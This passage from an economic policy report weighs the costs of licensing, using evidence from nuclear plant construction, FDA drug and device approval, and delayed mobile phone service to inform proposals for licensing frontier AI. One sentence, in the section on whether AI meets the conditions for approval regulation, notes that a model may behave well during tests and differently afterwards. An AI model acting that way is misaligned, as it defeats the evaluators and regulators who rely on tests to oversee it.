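Doubling only the time or only the interest rate adds $0.26 billion. Doubling both adds $1.03 billion, about half of which arises only because both doubled. If regulators caused the delay and financial markets raised the rate, there is no correct way to divide that half between them.

Eash-Gates et al. cite figures that put interest at about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s. Even if the overnight cost had not changed, that shift would have raised the total by 86%. Some of the higher interest only compensated lenders for inflation, so the real increase was smaller.

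Most American utilities also built one-off plants. Two plants with the same reactor could have different buildings, suppliers and contractors, which may be why repeating a design did not make it cheaper. Eash-Gates and his co-authors cite other research in which standardisation lowered costs in the United States and France.

In interviews, skilled workers at nuclear sites reported being unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing materials and tools, crowded work areas and clashes between crews. In another survey, at six plants, missing materials and tools accounted for 27% of the unproductive time, a supply problem that has little to do with safety rules.

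Vogtle is a useful test of the two-step system's effect on costs, because its owners had a combined licence and the project still had a large overrun. Concrete work at Vogtle and VC Summer went eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed, and steel work three to four times more slowly. However, these were the first American reactors begun in decades, so the builders had to relearn skills the industry had lost during the halt. If earlier regulation helped to cause the halt, it also contributed indirectly to some of Vogtle's problems.

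### How much of the increase came from safety rules?

Eash-Gates and his co-authors tried to answer this by splitting the cost of a plant into its parts. They started with 61 cost categories for one common type of plant in 1976 and 1987, and found that support activities such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings caused 72% of the cost increase between those years. Engineers call these "indirect costs", but the builder pays them, unlike the indirect costs this report covers, such as losses from deterred competitors or delayed products.

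A federal database from 1988 lists many reasons for the rise in support costs, including a growing number of safety rules, rework, constant design changes, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low worker morale. It doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

To get numbers, the researchers built a detailed model of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around a reactor. For each material, the construction cost is roughly

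volume × (price of the material + hourly wage / amount installed per hour)

Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of concrete installed per worker-hour at US nuclear sites fell by 50%, which doubled the labour cost of each cubic metre at a given wage. Steel productivity fell by 40%. In the construction industry as a whole, productivity fell by only about 14% over the period studied. The sharpest drop at nuclear sites came between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident.

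A new design caused most of the cost increase from 1987 to 2017. The AP1000, the reactor at Vogtle, can cool itself in an emergency by natural air flow. This requires a gap between the steel vessel and the concrete building around it, so each has to stand on its own, and the steel is five times thicker than before.

Over the whole period, direct containment costs more than doubled. The researchers then assigned the increase to three broad causes:

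- About 30% came from NRC inspectors and other safety staff interfering with work on site.
- About 30% came from research and development, including the new design.
- The remaining 40% or so came from a decline in workers' performance that safety rules did not directly require.

The commonly cited figure of a third for the share of the increase caused by safety rules is a low estimate for the containment building, because the researchers count the new cooling system as research and development although it was partly a safety measure. If all the research and development had been for safety, safety's share would be about 60%. The researchers acknowledge that regulation may also have caused part of the remaining 40%, for instance if frequent redesigns damaged morale.

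The result is harder to extend to a whole plant. The direct cost of the containment building was only 3–4% of the total in 1976 and 1987. It is also the largest structure built to nuclear safety standards, so safety rules may have had less effect on other parts of the plant, such as the turbine hall. The model leaves out interest, so it excludes any financing costs that regulatory delay added.

### Did other countries avoid the escalation?

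If American licensing caused the cost escalation, countries that license reactors differently should have seen smaller increases. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. They found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and sometimes fell. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

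Koomey and his co-authors object that overnight costs hide the effect of long building times, which were one of the main problems. The French figures also leave out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs and all the interest. The full cost of France's reactors was €106 billion, not €73 billion. South Korea is the only country where costs clearly fell in the modern era, and its figures come from the national utility and have not been independently audited. Costs rose in West Germany, Canada and India.

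Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power, and Koomey, Hultman and Grubler were defending their own earlier studies. But much of their disagreement is about wording. Lovering and her co-authors say costs rose more slowly outside the United States, and Koomey and his co-authors say they still rose almost everywhere. IFP, an American think tank, reads the data similarly, with costs rising into the 1980s in most countries and then levelling off. The American increase was therefore unusually large, though some increase was normal.

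Foreign licensing systems are harder to credit with the difference. France had one state-owned utility that repeatedly built the same few designs, while dozens of American utilities each ran their own projects. Two recent European reactors, Olkiluoto 3 in Finland and Flamanville 3 in France, also ran far over budget and schedule. The overruns at Flamanville 3 suggest that France's licensing system was not enough to keep costs down once the country had stopped building reactors regularly.

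The best-supported estimate is that safety rules directly caused about a third of the cost increase, but it is based on one building. The share for a whole plant could be well above or below a third. It was probably higher for the reactors under construction in 1979, which had to meet the new rules partway through. The collapse in demand growth would have ended many projects under any licensing system. Regulators almost never refused a licence, so licensing could have stopped the industry only by adding cost, delay and risk.

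The evidence cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the Three Mile Island accident, since utilities, lenders and local residents would have become more cautious even if the NRC had changed nothing. It also cannot separate the effect of bad management from that of the constant redesigns that made good management difficult. Finally, it measures only costs and leaves out any safety benefits. The United States has not had another core meltdown since 1979, and if the new rules helped to prevent one, part of the extra money was well spent.

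An AI developer would be less exposed to rule changes midway, and would pay less interest, because a training run lasts months and is much shorter than a ten-year construction project. But if the developer needed a licence to release its model, it would be in the same position after training as a utility with a finished plant and no permission to run it.

### The faster permits of 2026

The federal government has largely accepted the industry's diagnosis. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which cuts licensing fees and offers prizes for new technology (Broadband Breakfast, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework*, 2026). In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations.

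The new rule for advanced reactors, Part 53, followed on 25 March 2026. It is voluntary. Tison Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that applicants can propose their own safety measures and justify them with estimates of how likely various accidents are, instead of following detailed requirements written for older designs. Another rule, in force since May, lets applicants rely on general findings for up to 100 of 119 environmental questions, according to National Law Review's *NRC's Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026). In July the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of the older licensing systems and hopes to finish it around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026).

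The NRC has issued three construction permits for advanced reactors this year.

| Project | Application | Permit | Length of review | Plans to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer, Wyoming (TerraPower) | March 2024 | March 2026 | Under 18 months | Completion expected by February 2031 |
| Clinch River, Tennessee (Tennessee Valley Authority) | May 2025 | September 2026 | 14 months | No construction date |
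| Long Mott, Texas (Dow and X-energy) | March 2025 | November 2026 | 18 months | No final decision |

The NRC finished the technical review of Kemmerer nine months ahead of its first estimate, according to Power Magazine's *A Historic First* (2026), and completed the Clinch River review four months early. The official figures don't include the time before a review formally starts, and for Kemmerer they cover only the technical part. TerraPower received its Kemmerer permit two years after applying.

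None of these projects used Part 53, since all three companies applied before it was final. They chose the old two-step route, so each will need a separate operating licence after it has paid for the plant. This lets a company start with a less complete design, but it brings back the risk that the combined licence was meant to remove.

The permits have not yet led to a rush of building. The Tennessee Valley Authority is still negotiating over who will pay, and its chief executive wants to spare local customers the cost of a first-of-a-kind plant (World Nuclear News, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*, 2026). Dow will consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and says it will judge the project on competitiveness, readiness and whether it can afford the capital (World Nuclear News, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*, 2026). For both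 companies, the cost of construction is now a bigger obstacle than the wait for a permit.

Faster reviews may also be less thorough. The NRC has lost many staff, and the White House wants to cut nearly 200 more jobs in the 2027 budget year. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* (2026). The NRC says it still reviews every application independently. If reviews do become less thorough, the licence will cost less but also remove less risk, so p* could rise or fall.

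Kemmerer will be the first real test of the reforms. A quick permit doesn't stop the NRC from changing its requirements during construction, which was the most damaging practice of the 1970s. If the rules stay the same until 2031 and the plant still costs far more than planned, site productivity and first-of-a-kind engineering will be the more likely causes. If the plant comes in near its budget, it will be hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to the regulator and how much to a simpler design.

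## How much does drug and device approval cost in delay and deterred innovation?

An AI developer with an untested model is more like a drug company than a utility applying for a reactor licence. The utility wants to use a technology with a long operating record, while the drug company usually doesn't know whether its new molecule works or whom it might harm, and has to find out through tests supervised by a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This similarity may be why so many AI licensing proposals borrow from the FDA. In 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an FDA-like regime for AI (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024, *An FDA for AI?*). Economists have been trying to measure the costs of drug approval since the early 1970s, and they still disagree about them.

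### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a new molecule on animals, then needs the FDA's permission to test it on people. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity, normally in healthy volunteers, and Phase II and III trials look for safety and effectiveness in patients with the disease. The company sends the results to the FDA in a very large application, and the agency decides whether the company may sell the drug. After approval, the FDA can demand further trials, collect reports of harm, change the label or take the drug off the market.

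Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and Ezell argue that most of the cost lies in the required experiments, not in the agency's decision. A faster review therefore saves companies only part of the expense, but the review can still take a long time. Before 1962, a new drug took about two years to get from its first clinical tests to approval, according to an estimate used by the economist Sam Peltzman in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). In 1991, the FDA's review alone took an average of 33 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

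The agency can shorten trials by accepting a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as a shrinking tumour that stands in for longer survival. Patients get the drug sooner, but nobody yet knows whether it extends their lives. Companies are supposed to settle such questions after approval but often don't. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

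### The error that is hard to see

A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful or useless product (a Type I error) or by rejecting a good one (a Type II error). Delay is a temporary version of the second error, since patients go without a good drug until the agency approves it.

Suppose a new heart drug would save 1,000 lives a year. If the FDA takes an extra year to approve it, 1,000 more people die, but their deaths are recorded as heart disease and their families have no reason to blame the agency. If the FDA approves a drug that kills 100 people, doctors can trace the deaths to the drug, the families can sue and Congress can hold hearings. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for more evidence than one who counts every death equally.

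Thalidomide shows how strongly people react to visible harm. The FDA had kept the drug off the American market under existing law, although some doctors had received it for experiments. Reports of babies born with deformities in Europe still alarmed the public, and Peltzman doubts that Congress would have passed the 1962 drug amendments without those reports. The amendments mainly required proof that a drug works, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety.

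The 1962 drug amendments also reversed what happened if the FDA did nothing. Before then, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA blocked it within a period of at most 180 days. Afterwards, the company had to wait for the FDA to approve the drug, with no time limit. The Senate negotiators' draft and the Sanders bill on AI differ in the same way.

People waiting for a product sometimes know what they are missing. AIDS patients knew that companies were testing drugs for their disease, and activists protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988. Anthropic's customers likewise knew what they had lost when the company withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026. Licensing mistakes would be much harder to notice if licences covered training runs rather than releases, because people would not know what a model that was never trained could have done for them.

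### New drugs after 1962

Peltzman counted the new drugs introduced before and after the amendments. He separated new chemical entities, which contain a single chemical that nobody had sold before, from new combinations and copies of older drugs.

| Average number a year | 1951–62 | 1963–70 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 41.5 | 16.1 | −61% |
| Combinations and copies | 297.9 | 94.4 | −68% |

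To estimate what would have happened without the law, he assumed that companies want a certain stock of drugs on the market, and that this stock depends on how many prescriptions people fill and how much they spend on doctors. Each year companies close part of the gap between the stock they want and the stock they have:

new drugs = *k* × (wanted stock − existing stock)

Using data for 1948 to 1962, Peltzman estimated that companies introduced enough drugs each year to close about 0.67 of the gap between the number they wanted and the number they had (*k* in his equation). If they wanted 500 drugs and had 440, they would introduce about 40 that year. With the actual prescription and spending figures for the years after 1962, the equation gave 41 new chemical entities a year, 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall to the 1962 amendments and estimated that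 their net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

Critics replied that discoveries were already falling before the amendments. Peltzman's own annual figures partly support this, since new chemical entities fell from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman attributed that fall to market conditions and predicted a recovery, but his equation rests on only 15 annual observations. If the easy discoveries had run out and the number would have stayed at 27 anyway, the amendments would account for a loss of about 11 drugs a year instead of 25.

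Comparison with Britain offers a rough check on Peltzman's estimate, because a worldwide shortage of discoveries should have affected both countries. In 1960–61 American companies introduced 1.13 new chemical entities for every one introduced in Britain. In 1966–71 the ratio was 0.52, a fall of 54%. Peltzman's equation implies a fall of 66% for the same period, so the comparison supports a large effect, though a somewhat smaller one than Peltzman's estimate. Peltzman thinks the comparison understates the damage, because British companies also wanted to sell in America and would have dropped some drugs that the American rules made unprofitable. The comparison also starts from only two years of data, and either year could have been unusual.

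Another criticism is that consumers lost nothing when ineffective drugs disappeared, as the law intended. If the FDA had mainly removed worthless products, one might expect copies and combinations to fall much more than new chemicals. They fell only slightly more, though this is weak evidence because a new chemical can be useless too. Peltzman estimated the value of the missing drugs first from what people had been willing to buy and then from expert evaluations, and both times concluded that the lost benefits were much larger than the avoided waste. That paper left out the law's effects on safety, so the 5–10% figure doesn't count any disaster like thalidomide that the FDA prevented.

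The rules also seem to have changed which companies developed new drugs. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon call regulation a major factor in the rising cost and risk of drug development, and they find that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies. That is consistent with fixed compliance costs, which weigh more heavily on smaller companies, though large companies may also have gained ground for other reasons.

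Comparing approval dates in America and Europe would show how long patients in one waited for drugs already available in the other. Counts of new drugs do not distinguish drugs that arrived late from drugs that never arrived. But the gap in dates depends partly on where a company chose to apply first, and the standards have changed. European regulators long accepted cheaper trials and summaries of the data instead of full reports. According to Carpenter and Ezell, Europe then moved towards the American system, and many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two. A European lead in the 1960s is therefore weak evidence of which side holds drugs back today.

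### Paying for faster reviews

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications. In return the agency accepted deadlines, and by 2008 it was promising a decision on 90% of applications within ten months. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews were worth 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They got this range by estimating the economic gain from earlier sales and converting it into an equivalent amount of health, not by counting patients who survived. They also estimated that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000 life-years. On these figures, the law gained at least 124,000 life-years.

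The harm from a single bad drug could reverse that result. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his co-authors estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks in the United States, 44% of them fatal. If each person who died lost 16 years of life, even the lower figure implies a loss of about 620,000 life-years, twice the highest estimate of the gain from faster reviews. Another FDA official dismissed Graham's figure as the product of a mathematical model built on assumptions. The agency might well have approved Vioxx under the old system too, but later, in which case the 1992 law caused only the deaths from the extra months of sales.

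Carpenter was more worried about the deadlines than about speed in general. In 2008 he and his co-authors reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved within two months of their deadline were much more likely to have serious safety problems later. A drug counted as having a problem if the company withdrew it or the FDA gave it a "black box" warning, its strongest label warning. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and Carpenter replied that the agency's records had mistakes too. In his corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had such problems, compared with 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

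About 13 of the 88 drugs had problems. At the lower rate there would have been four, so the dispute is over about nine drugs in 13 years. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large, but the two groups of drugs may have differed in other ways. If reviewers spent longer on difficult cases, for example, those drugs would have reached the deadline more often and also turned out worse. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a longer study, confirmed that decisions pile up just before deadlines and again linked timing to safety. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli cleaned the data, added variables they thought the study had wrongly left out, and found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer.

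The two sets of results are compatible. Shorter reviews can benefit patients on average even if officials make worse decisions in the last weeks before a deadline, and in that case adding reviewers would help more than extending the deadline. The value of speed also depends heavily on the product, and few drugs bring as much benefit per day saved as the vaccines approved in 2020. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later paper on the same trade-off, finds that accelerating their approval had unprecedented net benefits because it helped the economy as well as people's health.

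### How much proof should a drug need?

The FDA usually requires that a useless drug have no more than a 2.5% chance of passing its trial, whether the drug is for a mild illness or a cancer that kills nearly everyone. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked which threshold would do the least total harm for each disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published the final version under the same title.

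In their model half the patients in a trial get the drug and the other half get a placebo or the existing treatment. The trial produces a score, which averages zero for a useless drug and some higher number *μ* for an effective one. The regulator approves the drug if the score exceeds a bar, written λ. Approving a useless drug costs each patient *c*₁, because the model assumes that the drug has side effects. Rejecting an effective one costs each patient *c*₂, because the disease goes on untreated. A drug has an even chance of being useful, so the expected harm after the trial is proportional to

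*c*₁ × (chance that a useless drug passes) + *c*₂ × (chance that an effective drug fails)

Raising the bar lowers the first chance and raises the second. For a trial of a given size, the total is smallest when

λ = *μ*/2 − ln(*c*₂/*c*₁)/*μ*

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the logarithm is zero and the bar is halfway between the two average scores. A deadlier disease raises *c*₂, which lowers the bar.

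Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated the harm from disease and from side effects using national figures on death and disability in 2010. They scored a disease's severity from zero to one by adding its deaths to the years that patients lived with disability, then dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They measured side effects in the same way and arrived at 0.07 for every drug.

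For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each half, which makes *μ* about 2.83. The formula gives an approval threshold of 1.42 − 0.82, or 0.60, compared with the usual 1.96. A drug with no effect would pass more than a quarter of the time. For prostate cancer, the best trial has 2,414 patients in each half, which makes *μ* about 4.34 and raises the threshold to 2.25.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
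|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

If the model is right, the FDA is too strict for the 20 of the working paper's 25 diseases whose best figure is above 2.5%, and too lenient for the other five. In the 2019 version, the best figure ranges from 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and from 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

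Larger trials cause more delay. In the model, the delay from each additional patient in each half of the trial does 0.004% as much harm as rejecting an effective drug, so a trial with 1,027 patients in each half does about 4% as much harm as a wrongful rejection. For common and deadly diseases, the best trial size falls as severity rises, because so many people are waiting for the result.

The 27.9% figure assumes that an effective drug relieves the entire burden of the disease, but most cancer drugs do much less. If a drug relieved only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the relevant severity would be 0.07. One viral pneumonia in the table of results has the same severity and affects a similarly small number of people, and its best figure is 4.5%. The 27.9% figure also assumes even odds that a drug works. If only a quarter of the drugs that reached these trials worked, and the trial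 stayed the same size, the best figure for pancreatic cancer would fall to about 16%.

The FDA has not adopted such thresholds. It has published guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine earlier evidence with new data. But the first approach in the guidance still sets the trial's standard by its Type I error rate, according to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog.

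The model would be harder to apply to an AI licence. A patient with pancreatic cancer bears most of the risk of a bad drug and also stands to gain from a good one, so it is reasonable to lower the standard for approval when the illness is severe. Most victims of a catastrophe caused by an AI model would never have chosen to use it. In the formula, *c*₁ would have to include the harm to everyone who could be affected, and nobody has an estimate of that nearly as solid as 0.07.

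### The first device of its kind

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Companies can sell most Class I devices, such as bandages, without a review. For most Class II devices, they must show that the product is much like one already on the market. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally need their own evidence of safety and effectiveness.

Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compared the first company to bring a new type of high-risk device to the FDA with the companies that followed. The first waited considerably longer for approval. Technical novelty did not explain much of the difference, but reviews became faster once the FDA published guidelines on the evidence it wanted. The first company seems to bear the delay while the FDA learns how to evaluate the device, and later applicants benefit. Stern also found that small companies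 were less likely to go first, which makes sense if they can't afford to wait.

An AI licence might have this problem permanently, since each new frontier model can do things that earlier ones couldn't, which raises questions that no guidelines cover yet. The second developer to reach a given capability would have an easier review. A developer might therefore hold back to let a rival go first, which would lower the risk from racing but also delay the product for everybody.

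Parker Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, used difference-in-differences to compare types of device that the FDA moved to a less strictly regulated class with similar types that it didn't move. Innovation rose in the deregulated types, especially among small and inexperienced companies. More companies entered, and the prices of procedures that used the devices fell. Rogers found no measurable increase in deaths and serious injuries from defective devices. In some cases they declined, and he suggests that companies took more care because lighter regulation exposed them to more lawsuits.

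This is some of the best evidence that approval deters useful products, but the FDA chose which devices to move to a lighter class, and it presumably chose ones that had proved safe. The results support loosening the rules after years of experience with a product. They don't show what would have happened if those devices had started in the lighter class, and regulators have no such experience with a new kind of AI system.

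### When approval enlarges a market

Approval could also bring more products to market, because buyers trust what the regulator has checked. As an invented example, suppose half of all new drugs work. A working drug is worth $200 to a patient, a useless one is worth nothing, and either costs $120 to supply. Doctors who can't tell them apart would pay at most $100, so nobody could sell even a good drug at a profit. If mandatory tests raised the cost of each treatment to $150 and doctors then trusted every approved drug, companies could sell working drugs at a profit for up to $200.

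The benefit shrinks when most products are good. If 90% of new drugs worked, doctors would pay up to $180 without tests, and society would gain $60 from the average treatment. With the tests, society would gain $50 from each of the nine in ten treatments that worked, or $45 on average, even before counting the cost of testing the failures.

Peltzman raised this possibility in a footnote. A private certifier might struggle because people could use its ratings without paying for them, and doctors would distrust ratings that drug companies had paid for. If approval had filled that gap, the number of new drugs could have risen after 1962. Instead it fell by more than half, and he found no strong evidence that each new drug sold more than before. However, the FDA was already vetting drugs for safety in 1962, so his figures only test whether proof of effectiveness added enough trust to cover its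 cost, not how many drugs people would buy if nobody checked them.

For AI, the effect would probably be strongest for small developers that sell to cautious customers such as hospitals and banks. Those customers now have to judge an unfamiliar company for themselves, and many choose a famous one instead. With licensing, a small developer that could afford the tests could show them a licence they trusted.

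### Does frontier AI meet the conditions for approval regulation?

Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval works because the FDA can identify the product, measure its risks and see whether the company has done the tests, conditions that people rarely notice. They wrote in 2024 that frontier AI fell short on all three, though not necessarily permanently.

| Condition | New drugs | Frontier AI at the end of 2026 |
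|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | One molecule with a legal definition | A named model, which developers and users can alter after release |
| Measurable risks | Known types of harm, with rates from large trials | Tests for particular dangers, but no accepted rates for catastrophes |
| Observable testing | Registered trials, run in regulated hospitals | Mostly tests inside the company, with some government access |

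The first condition is partly met. The US government had no trouble identifying the models it restricted in the summer of 2026. But a developer can change what a model can do by retraining it slightly or connecting it to new software, and a regulator would have to decide which changes make it a new product that needs new approval. With an open-weight model, thousands of strangers can make those changes. The FDA avoids most of this difficulty even when it regulates AI, because a medical device has a stated use that reviewers can test. By May 2024 it had authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to a footnote in *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on approval regulation for frontier AI.

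The risks of AI are harder to measure than those of drugs. Toxicologists have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so they know what to look for and how often it occurs. A trial with 2,000 patients will usually reveal a side effect that affects one in a hundred. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe with repeated trials. AI testers rely mainly on red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial firms before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices because nobody had imagined one. A model, unlike a drug, may also learn to behave well during tests and differently afterwards. The US government's classified benchmark measures hacking ability, which is one of the easier dangers to test.

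Governments could get better access to the tests fairly quickly, for example through the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes. At present, outsiders mostly depend on what companies tell them, so they can't easily check charges like Mowshowitz's about Anthropic's safety frameworks. Government agencies supervise banks much more closely, with more than 60,000 examiners. A regulator also needs to know that a model exists. Carpenter and Ezell think the companies that supply computing power might be able to detect large training runs, unless the developer goes to a country that doesn't monitor for them.

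Carpenter and Ezell also suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with few firms. If so, market concentration, one of the indirect costs of licensing, may also make licensing more effective.

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic than Carpenter and Ezell. It argues for seriously considering approval regulation, but lists groundwork governments should do first. Carpenter and Ezell would let the system grow out of lighter rules such as registration and incident reports, as drug regulation did. In 1906 Congress let the government remove bad drugs from the market. It added a review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, each time after a crisis. They admit that this approach has a serious flaw for catastrophic risks, because society might not easily recover from the event that taught regulators what to look for.

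## How can innovation that never happened be measured?

Peltzman had to infer his 25 missing drugs a year from an equation, because a drug that nobody develops has no sales, patients or approval date. Economists have other indirect ways to estimate what a rule has prevented, but the results vary a lot. This matters because society can lose far more from a missing product than from an expensive one.

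### Why a missing product costs more than an expensive one

Suppose a hypothetical service costs $20 a month to supply and sells at that price to 800,000 people. Each $1 increase in the price would drive away 10,000 of them, so nobody would buy it at $100. Customers gain the difference between what the service is worth to them and what they pay. That difference averages $40, so together they gain $32 million a month.

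A $2 tax drives away 20,000 customers who valued the service at about $1 more than it cost to supply, so society loses $20,000 a month. The tax that the remaining customers pay is a transfer. If a rule keeps the service off the market, society loses the whole $32 million, 1,600 times as much, minus whatever the service would have cost to develop.

Economic models often miss the larger loss because they take the set of products as fixed. Romer (1994), in *New goods, old theory, and the welfare costs of trade restrictions*, calculated the difference for a model country that imports its machines. Foreign suppliers must pay a fixed cost before they can sell each kind of machine there. If the government surprises them with a 10% tariff after they have paid, local firms buy 19% less of each machine and output falls by 10%. Tariff revenue makes up for most of that, so national income falls by only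 1%. If the suppliers expect the tariff, they never introduce 19% of the kinds of machine, and national income falls by 19.8%.

Romer calls this an example, not a general proof. He thinks the model makes demand too sensitive to price, which exaggerates both losses. It also assumes that half of the country's output goes to foreign suppliers. On the other hand, it leaves out that one machine can make another more useful, which would increase the loss. The model shows that the loss can be large but is a poor guide to how large it usually is.

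### Mobile phones that arrived ten years late

When a product arrives late, economists can use its later sales to estimate the value lost to the delay. *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997) does this for mobile phones in the United States. The technology was ready in the early 1970s, but service began only in 1983 because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the use of radio frequencies, could not decide whether to give the market to AT&T, to its rivals or to both. Hausman puts the delay at seven to ten years.

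He collected prices and subscriber numbers for the 30 largest metropolitan areas from 1989 to 1993. Prices in a city partly reflect local demand, which would distort a simple comparison. He therefore used prices in other cities, along with taxes and construction costs, to isolate price differences that came from the cost of supply. He estimated that a 1% higher price reduces the number of subscribers by about 0.5%.

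The average subscriber paid about $49 a month. If demand follows a straight line, the bill would have to rise by about $96 ($49 divided by 0.51) before every customer had left. The average customer therefore gains half of that, $48 a month, and the 42 million subscribers of 1996 gain about $24 billion a year.

Hausman's headline figure is twice as high because he used a demand curve on which every 1% increase in price drives away the same percentage of customers. When customers are this insensitive to price, the gain on such a curve is infinite, since some people would pay any amount. He avoided this by measuring the gain only from the level of demand in 1985, when the industry's data begin, and got $49.8 billion a year.

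In a comment published with the paper, the economist Ariel Pakes objected that the result depends on demand at prices nobody has observed. Two demand curves can fit the data equally well and still imply different values for the customers who would pay the most. Pakes also criticised Hausman for leaving out competing products such as car phones and ordinary telephones. But he accepted the lower figure, because he found it hard to imagine that the businessperson who most valued a mobile phone would not pay more than $100 a month.

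Even if the shape of the curve is right, the estimates are imprecise. Hausman's standard errors imply a 95% range of about $8 billion to $40 billion for the straight line and $5 billion to $94 billion for the curve.

Next he had to estimate how many people would have bought mobile phones in 1983 if the service had already existed for ten years.

| Assumption about 1983 | Loss in that year (1994 dollars) |
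|---|---|
| Price and demand as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50% higher | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50% higher and demand half as great | $16.7 billion |

He puts the total cost of the delay at close to $100 billion. Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, replied that a 50% increase may be far too low. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, a difference of about $65 a month when spread over three years. On the straight-line estimate, that extra cost would leave about a third of the customers and a tenth of the gain, or $2.4 billion a year. Both figures are probably too low, since many customers in some cities were paying as much as $125 a month.

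Rosston also pointed out that the FCC's earlier plans, from 1974 and 1975, would have given each area a single operator, so an earlier launch might have meant a monopoly. Both objections suggest that Hausman overstated the loss. But he also left out the suppliers' profits and any later products that mobile phones made possible, and including them would make the loss larger.

The FCC could not have made this calculation in time. Around 1984, AT&T expected about a million mobile subscribers by 1999. The straight-line method would have valued a million subscribers at less than $0.6 billion a year, about a fortieth of its estimate for 1996.

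### French companies that stop below 50 employees

Many French labour rules apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. These companies must, for example, set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. A company that expects to reach 50 employees if its new product succeeds has a reason not to develop it.

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen looked for this behaviour in the records of 182,347 companies from 1994 to 2007. The share of companies with a patent rose with company size, but dropped just below 50 employees. Above 50 it rose again, more slowly than before.

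Companies just below the threshold may differ from others in ways unrelated to the rules. The researchers therefore also studied increases in foreign demand that the companies had not caused. If other countries start buying more pumps, for example, a French pump exporter has a reason to develop better ones. Companies generally patented more after such an increase, but those with just under 50 employees responded much less.

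In the model, the rules work like a 2.6% tax on the profits of every company with 50 or more employees. A company of that size has about 14 product lines. A slightly smaller company that adds the line taking it over the threshold earns the profit on one more line but pays the tax on all 14, which uses up about 36% of the gain. Given the model's figures for research costs, such a company innovates about 60% less than it would without the tax. A company well above the threshold loses only 2.6% of the gain from each new line and innovates about 5% less.

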